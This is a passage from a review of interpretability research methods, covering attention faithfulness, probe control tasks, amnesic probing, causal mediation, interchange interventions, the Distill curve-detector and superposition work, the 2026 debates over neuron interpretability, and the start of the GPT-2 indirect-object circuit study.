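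The adversarial models in Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply support Jain and Wallace more than its title suggests. On IMDb reviews, one adversary's attention differed from the original model's by an average of 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69, but its outputs differed by only 0.022 and its F1 score was just as high. On the diabetes data, however, an adversary with a similar difference in attention had an F1 score of 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention could still provide plausible explanations, but that the adversaries should worry anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. The two papers disagreed more about what an explanation had to be than about the results.

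### Graded faithfulness and falsifiable hypotheses

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers were testing faithfulness with different assumptions, usually without stating them. They identified three:

- **Models:** two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies on this assumption, since it matches the original's predictions with different attention weights.
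- **Predictions:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The constant-shift test belongs here.
- **Linearity:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Tests that delete or replace the highest-ranked parts depend on this.

None of these assumptions is strictly true. For example, one program can double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two, and they will always give the same answer. A method may therefore fail one of the tests because the test relies on a false assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Under their graded standard, a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They also insisted that models described as inherently interpretable, as attention models had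 been, should face the same tests as any other explanation. But they left measures of graded faithfulness to later work, so researchers still had no agreed way to decide whether a method was faithful enough.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, focused more on why researchers trusted untested methods. They blamed attractive pictures, a shortage of measurements and controlled studies with people, and above all a failure to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Gradient-based maps tend to emphasize edges, which people also notice, so researchers got "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true. They also cited one experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and another in which maps helped only slightly.

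They wanted researchers to keep using pictures and intuition, but as a source of hypotheses with a clear null outcome. If a map highlights the lawn for the network that recognises dogs by the grass around them, the hypothesis might be that replacing the grass with sand will lower the dog logit more than replacing an equal area elsewhere in the picture. If it doesn't, the hypothesis is wrong, however good the map looks.

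Leavitt and Morcos made the same criticism of research on single neurons, including work by Chris Olah and colleagues. Researchers often study a neuron by generating the image that activates it most strongly. Leavitt and Morcos repeated Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static, for which the generated image might be a plain grey square that looks nothing like static. Even an accurate picture of what activates a neuron doesn't show that the neuron matters to the network's behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) later judged that mechanistic and causal research came closer to their standard because it included testable hypotheses more often, but that its claims still needed stable components, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure.

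## 2018 to 2021: controls for probes and the first interventions on language models

Many researchers studying language models in these years wanted to know what information the activations held, such as which words were nouns. They usually used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations.

### How a probe works

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs a trained network on sentences whose words already have labels such as "noun" or "verb", and saves the activations for each word at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the saved activations, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest probe is linear. It computes one weighted sum of the activations h for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities:

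probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A and b are the numbers that training adjusts. More powerful probes add one or two layers of neurons.

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses parts of speech. The activations for "dog" usually identify the word, so a probe with enough training data can memorize that "dog" is a noun even if the network has no general representation of nouns. And if the network does have such a representation, its later layers may not use it.

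In 2018, the same year as the randomization tests on saliency maps, Zhang and Bowman exposed the first problem by using an untrained recurrent network as a baseline. Probes predicted parts of speech from it almost as accurately as from a trained network.

### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe could memorize. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

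They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags, using nearly 40,000 training sentences. The table shows results for its first layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest of these probes was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduced its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It left selectivity at 4.1.

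Selectivity also changed how the layers compared. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word representations, so by this score the second layer seemed to add little. The difference in selectivity was larger, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

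However, the most selective probe isn't always the most accurate. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 93.0% on the control. The simpler probe was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task, perhaps because some of the grammatical information isn't available in a simple form.

Other researchers agreed that probes need a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task gives each word only one tag, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the task rewards pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring the information needed to transmit the probe and the labels together, instead of accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method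 that uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method had the worst selectivity score on the control task, with 74.5% accuracy on random tags, but the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective.

Researchers still use the idea, and the control works best when it targets the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed two current language models for a property that was more common early in their written reasoning than late. A probe could therefore do well by detecting only a hidden state's position in the reasoning. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

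### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task for which the property was useless. The task was natural language inference, in which the network decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

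Probes then classified tense as past or present, a task on which guessing would score 50%. In one recurrent design, they scored 82.79% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.93% on the comparison network. Both networks started with word representations pretrained on other text, and most of the tense information came from these. With random starting representations, the scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%.

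The past-tense set was imperfect because the automatic method for labelling tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network classified pairs of strings made of the letters a and b by whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information but did the task equally well.

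Ravichander and colleagues concluded that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. If no probe can detect tense in a network, the network probably isn't using it, but a successful probe is only weak evidence that the network needs tense.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to find a property, removed it from the activations, and measured what happened to the network's predictions. They studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. A linear probe identifies directions in the activations that help it predict a property. For one direction w of length 1, the removal is

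h′ = h − (w·h)w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Elazar and colleagues then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing directions can damage predictions regardless of what those directions represent.

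The table shows how often BERT still produced the right word after its final activations were changed. Its accuracy before the change was about 94%, because its input included the word in this version of the test.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
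| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The results for parts of speech are the most convincing, because removing random directions lowered accuracy much less. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words from 82% to 17% for words such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. Probes could easily detect where phrases start, yet removing that information did not lower accuracy.

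Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations were important, but the evidence hardly supports this. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Accuracy in the hidden-word test fell to 4.7% whether the directions removed were random or chosen for grammatical relations. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, such a result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

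*Amnesic Probing* found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT, but it tested only six properties, too few to rule one out. The paper also warned that its method removes only what a linear probe can find, and may remove other information correlated with the property. BERT may also use a property in earlier layers even if removing it from the final layer has no effect. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers somewhat reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words.

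### Tracing an effect through the network

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, replaced some of a model's activations with activations from a second run on a slightly different text, so they didn't need a probe to choose what to change. Their method came from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads like the aspirin, as intermediate steps between a model's input and its output.

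They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to its activation from the run with "man". The change in the ratio shows how much of the effect passes through that neuron. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

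They then averaged the total effect over many sentences about professions, leaving out words such as "actress" that specify a gender by definition. The average was 112.28 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so training had produced the effect. Changing 4% of the neurons, chosen for their large individual effects, matched the result of changing all of them.

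To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing 10 of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all. Many heads reduced the effect, cancelling part of what others contributed, so the other 134 may still have mattered. The effect was also much weaker in this experiment. It was 0.25, compared with 0.07 for random weights, and only 0.115 before Vig and colleagues filtered out sentences with negative or small effects.

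Testing components one at a time could badly underestimate their combined effect. In the small model, the indirect effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

An indirect effect shows that a neuron matters to an output, but not what the neuron represents. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues made the more specific prediction that if an activation stores a particular quantity, replacing it should change the output to a value that a researcher can calculate in advance. They called the replacement an interchange intervention, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts had introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020).

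Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and a researcher thinks it first adds x and y and stores the result in one activation. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), saves that activation, and copies it into a run on (4, 5, 6). The network would normally output 15, but if the hypothesis is right, it now adds the copied 3 to the 6 and outputs 9.

A single test isn't enough, because a network that stores y + z would also output 9. Copying from a run on (1, 2, 7) separates the two hypotheses:

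| What the activation stores | Output after copying from (1, 2, 3) | Output after copying from (1, 2, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| y + z | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| x + y + z | 6 | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 15 | 15 |

The case in the last row can occur even when a probe is perfectly accurate. Geiger and colleagues described a network with three neurons that compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and an output that depends only on the second neuron. A probe can read x + y from the first neuron without error, but replacing that neuron's activation does not change the output.

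The proposed algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching activation. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs, so checking the variable x + y completely would require testing a million ordered pairs of inputs. The researcher would also have to find and test the activation that stores z. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later presented a general theory that also covers variables that a network spreads across many neurons.

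Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a version of BERT that judged with 88.5% accuracy whether one sentence implied another. One hypothesis was that BERT computed the relation between the two sentences' object phrases and used it to reach its answer. Probes found this relation at nearly every location tested, and accounting for selectivity made no real difference. Interchange interventions supported the hypothesis at only a few locations. Even at the best one, the hypothesized algorithm matched BERT on only part of the 1,000 examples, so the explanation was partial. A recurrent network that was only 46% accurate matched the algorithm on far fewer examples.

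For partial matches like this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

interchange intervention accuracy = matching swaps / all swaps tested

They illustrated it with a small network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true. The network is right on all four possible inputs, and the hypothesis is that each of its two neurons stores one input. On the input (true, false), the first neuron's activation is 0.45. On (false, true), the second neuron's is 0.50. If the hypothesis is right, combining these two activations should give "true", but the network outputs "true" only when their sum is above 1, and here it is 0.95. The network's output differs from the hypothesis's prediction on 6 of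 32 such swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm's answer is "false" in 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always output "false" would score 75%. Interchange intervention accuracy needs a baseline, as probe accuracy does. In the BERT study, Geiger and colleagues had partly dealt with this by also looking separately at swaps that should change the answer.

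Researchers later called the same copying operation activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to the 2020 papers by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, although a popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper. Patching alone shows only that an activation affects the output, whereas causal abstraction also requires an algorithm that predicts the new output. Patching became a standard way to search for circuits, and from 2023 researchers found that both kinds of test could mislead.

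## 2020 to 2021: several kinds of evidence for one claim in the Distill circuits work

While other researchers were swapping activations in language models, a team at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying single neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to label ImageNet photographs. The team published its work in the online journal *Distill*, starting in 2020. It had no decisive test of what a neuron detects, so it combined several weaker tests that could go wrong in different ways.

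### Three claims and an appeal to biology

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal. The team had seen the same two families of neurons in four vision networks, including InceptionV1.

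Olah and colleagues thought interpretability researchers had no shared way to judge results. Some researchers wanted to benchmark explanation methods, and others wanted user studies. Both would measure whether a method was useful, but Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether a claim about a network was true. They proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims narrow enough to be proved wrong. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how changing its weights will affect it.

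*Zoom In* also defended qualitative evidence, citing Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope, which changed biology. But it is easy to pick a successful example in hindsight. The paper also mentions Theodor Schwann, who argued in 1839 that all living things are made of cells, but was badly wrong in claiming that cells form in much the same way as crystals.

### Seven arguments about ten neurons

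The team's main test case was a family of ten neurons (here, each a convolutional filter) in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a different orientation.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) divides the idea that these neurons detect curves into four claims: curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour or texture; the neurons have no important second function; and the family covers all orientations. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments, each of which supports only some of these claims.

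**Feature visualization** starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image x in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here η sets the size of each step. The result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied images, which makes a coincidence less likely. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons, 3b:379, showed clocks, so a viewer might have taken it for a clock detector. A generated image, unlike a photograph, contains only what raised the activation. But it shows what activates the neuron most, and the neuron might respond more weakly to something quite different.

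**Dataset examples** show how the neuron responds to real photographs, including at ordinary levels of activation. Neuron 3b:379 fired in only 11% of cases. Its strongest activations came from clear curves, and its weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Cammarata also labelled over 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, as curve, imperfect curve, curve in an opposing orientation, or unrelated.

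Strong activations nearly always went with curves, but they were so rare that they were invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurred. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size:

contribution of activation a = a × probability of a

If a neuron reaches 500 on 0.2% of patches and 10 on 5% of them, the strong activations are 25 times rarer but contribute twice as much to its average activation (1.0 compared with 0.5). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of 3b:379's activation.

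Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. They made pictures of what had activated the neuron in the "unrelated" patches, and many showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Their explanation may well be right, but they looked for missed curves only after the labels had failed to match the neuron's activations, and their pictures came from the same kind of optimization as feature visualization. Having a second person relabel the patches blind would have been a better check. The neuron fired weakly or not at all on most patches with curves, which the team also blamed partly on labelling errors.

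**Synthetic examples** are simple drawings in which researchers can change one property at a time, without objects such as clocks or wheels that might themselves cause the response. Some drawn curves raised the activation of neuron 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its ImageNet average. Colour made little difference, and angles had less effect than curves. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues described the neurons as fragile. The method also tests only the shapes that researchers think to draw.

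**Joint tuning** tests whether the neurons form a family. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron, and as it stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. Ten neurons that detected unrelated things wouldn't do this. However, the curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks around a clock face. Rotating a photograph rotates both, so this test can't separate the two responses. The detectors also left gaps in the range of orientations, which are partly filled by neurons that detect two curves at once.

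The fifth argument, **implementation**, comes from the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of the ten neurons to a simpler curve detector in the layer before. When the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small curves along a larger one. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. A second important cause of the neuron's firing should be visible in the weights, and the researchers saw none. But they did not understand many of the smaller weights, which might matter in combination.

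**Feature use** addresses a problem in earlier research with probes, which was that a network may encode a property it never uses. Neurons in the next layer that seem to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors as expected. This shows that later neurons receive the information, but not how much the network's final answer depends on it.

The last argument comes from a handwritten circuit. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group built artificial curve neurons by choosing the weights themselves. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one member of the group did this without looking at the trained weights, for a circuit of about 50,000 parameters. The task was made easier because many neurons are rotated copies of one another, which Shah estimated cut the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

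The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the originals over a range of radii and orientations. An explanation with a missing step would probably have failed this test. But the artificial neurons could not handle varied colours and textures as the originals could, so the explanation accounts for the geometry better than for the claim that many kinds of curve activate the neurons. Two circuits can also give similar outputs by different methods, so the case that InceptionV1 works in the same way depends on the fifth argument as well as this one.

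Olah and colleagues accepted that the neurons might still, in rare cases, fire for a second reason. They thought their evidence met the standards of neuroscience, from which they had borrowed three of the seven methods. It was much stronger than the evidence for most saliency maps, and several of the tests could have shown their claim to be false.

### When agreement counts for less

"If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big," Cammarata and colleagues wrote. This depends on whether the tests can fail independently. Suppose each of seven tests has a 30% chance of supporting a false explanation. If their errors are independent, all seven will support it with probability 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%. If there is also a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes every test succeed, the probability is

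0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁷ ≈ 10%

and more tests with the same fault will hardly reduce it.

The seven arguments overlap. To interpret the weights between two neurons, the researchers had to decide what each neuron detected, and they usually did so from its feature visualization. If the visualizations were misleading, the fifth and sixth arguments could be wrong too. The drawings and the handwritten circuit depend less on the visualizations.

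The team picked curve detectors partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months. For most neurons, they considered a feature visualization and some dataset examples together to be strong evidence. Later experiments found problems with both methods.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied dataset examples in a language model by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and looking for what those sentences had in common. The top sentences from one collection of text often seemed to share a clear concept, but those from another collection suggested a different concept for the same neuron. Directions across many neurons had the same problem. One reason was that any one collection covers only a narrow range of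 possible English sentences. ImageNet is also a selection, with about a hundred dog breeds among its categories, so the top photographs for a neuron may show only part of what activates it.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what activates a network. Participants saw images that strongly activated part of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate that part more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92% after seeing ordinary photographs, the baseline. Guessing would give 50%. Photographs helped more whether the researchers had picked the visualizations by hand or at random.

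Supporters of feature visualization could reply that its purpose is to show what causes a unit to activate. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked people which of two patches of a photograph would change the unit's activation more if it were covered. People were right 60% of the time without help, 68% with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as ordinary photographs, so the visualizations helped a little, but hardly more than a much simpler method.

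Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, showed that a feature visualization could be entirely misleading. They modified a network by adding a small circuit that distinguished natural photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimization and sent the two along different paths. The visualization then showed a picture the researchers had chosen, while the network treated photographs as before. The picture still accurately showed what raised the activation, but along a path that photographs never used.

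Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks also process visualizations very differently from natural images, so their criticism is relevant to InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. The claim that the curve detectors respond to curves holds up fairly well, because the photographs, the drawings and the handwritten circuit all support it. The criticism is more serious for the interpretations of the many neurons that researchers had judged at a glance.

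### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Olah and colleagues recognized that some neurons, unlike curve detectors, respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major obstacle to understanding circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

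Olah and colleagues based their explanation on one circuit. In a middle layer, a neuron detected cars by combining wheels at the bottom of an area with windows at the top. The next layer had no neuron as specific to cars. Instead, the car neuron connected to several neurons there that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it let the network store more features than it had neurons.

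A small example shows how this could work. Suppose neurons A, B and C each fire at 1 for a different breed of dog, and all three fire at 1 for a car. A later neuron can recover the car by computing

max(0, A + B + C − 2)

This gives 1 for a car and 0 for any one breed. It fails if all three breeds appear at once, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular, and each could hold a feature with only slight interference.

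Superposition can cause polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a network that only has to tell moving things from stationary ones might use one neuron for both dogs and cars because the task treats them alike, even if it has neurons to spare.

There was much less evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 than for curve detectors. *Zoom In* argued that a later layer could separate the features again, but it didn't identify a neuron that did so, as the last neuron in the example does. Identifying one would have supplied the sixth argument, feature use, which the team had made for curves.

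The idea was nevertheless very influential. Other researchers later produced superposition in small networks built for the purpose, and many turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the mixed features. Gorton (2024) applied this method to InceptionV1, including its curve detectors, and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

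### A co-discoverer changes his mind

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread the car circuit. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. The car neuron does connect to the dog neurons, but according to Cammarata nothing downstream uses the combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and says he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

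If so, the main example from a trained vision network lacked the step that would have made it superposition. It is hard to prove that nothing in the network uses a combination of neurons, because that use could itself be spread over many neurons. The small networks also show that superposition can occur, even if it does not occur in InceptionV1. But people who say superposition explains the neurons of large trained networks now bear more of the burden of proof.

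Cammarata has also changed his mind about the cat and car neuron, which he now thinks responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had explicitly denied that the neuron detected anything cats and cars had in common, and cited the neuron's feature visualization as evidence. Drawings of plain V shapes could help decide between the two interpretations, as drawings of curves did for the curve detectors.

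Cammarata blames InceptionV1's design for much of what remained hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after he retrained it with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of them easily interpretable. This shows that a network of this size can be interpretable, but the improved network is a different one, so he also retrained the original design. He followed the least interpretable neurons he could find there and saw them expand from one meaning into closely related ones.

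He calls this pattern recursive generalization. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated how many jobs each neuron had, counting its positive and negative activations separately:

| Result | Share of positive or negative sides |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
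| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what the auditor treats as one thing. The second is a serious difficulty because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. "Iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to someone who had not watched the neuron develop. A null baseline would help, such as the share of random mixtures that the same auditor would also judge to have one main job.

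In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did compare neurons with random directions, using another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant function, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. They also tested whether written descriptions of a neuron could predict its activations, a method researchers had largely automated by then.

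*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from outside Goodfire, gives partial support. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model added "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its output is the same in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron is still only a small part of an explanation.

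The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) raised a similar problem of scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had one clear job, nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts. The result doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to test it in a separate study.

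Other researchers were cautious, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had helped to introduce interchange interventions, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

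testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire's results came from, and suggested trying gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is the same check that had exposed the illusion in BERT, where neurons seemed to have one meaning until researchers looked at a different collection of text.

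## 2022 to 2023: testing circuits by removing and replacing their parts

The *Distill* researchers collected many kinds of evidence about a few neurons, and readers had to judge how strong it was overall. From 2022, researchers studying language models tried to quantify how accurate an explanation of a whole circuit was. They removed or replaced parts of the model and measured how much of a behaviour remained.

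### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's performance by the logit difference:

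logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. At that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of this work, in seven groups:

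| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job using the information stored at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
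| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through every later head. Path patching isolates the direct effect of one head on a chosen receiver, which can be the model's output or a later head:

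1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, with one head's output taken from the copy and every other head held at its original output.
3. Record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

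Wang and colleagues first made the output the receiver. Patching three heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others, the negative name movers, raised it. They then made the name movers the receiver, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back towards the start of the sentence.

Path patching shows which heads affect which, but not what they do, so the researchers devised further tests for each group of heads. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a particular name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

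Wang and colleagues also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Using different names in the same positions reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause reduced it to −0.99, so "John" became the more likely answer. The S-inhibition heads therefore seem to pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. Wang and colleagues said they had skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

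### Three criteria for a circuit

To run the circuit without the other heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each of those heads' outputs with an average. Every test sentence repeats one name, and an average over those sentences would have preserved information about the repetition. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, using the same template to keep the grammar unchanged.

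Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's. M \ K and C \ K are the model and the circuit after the heads in set K have been removed. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
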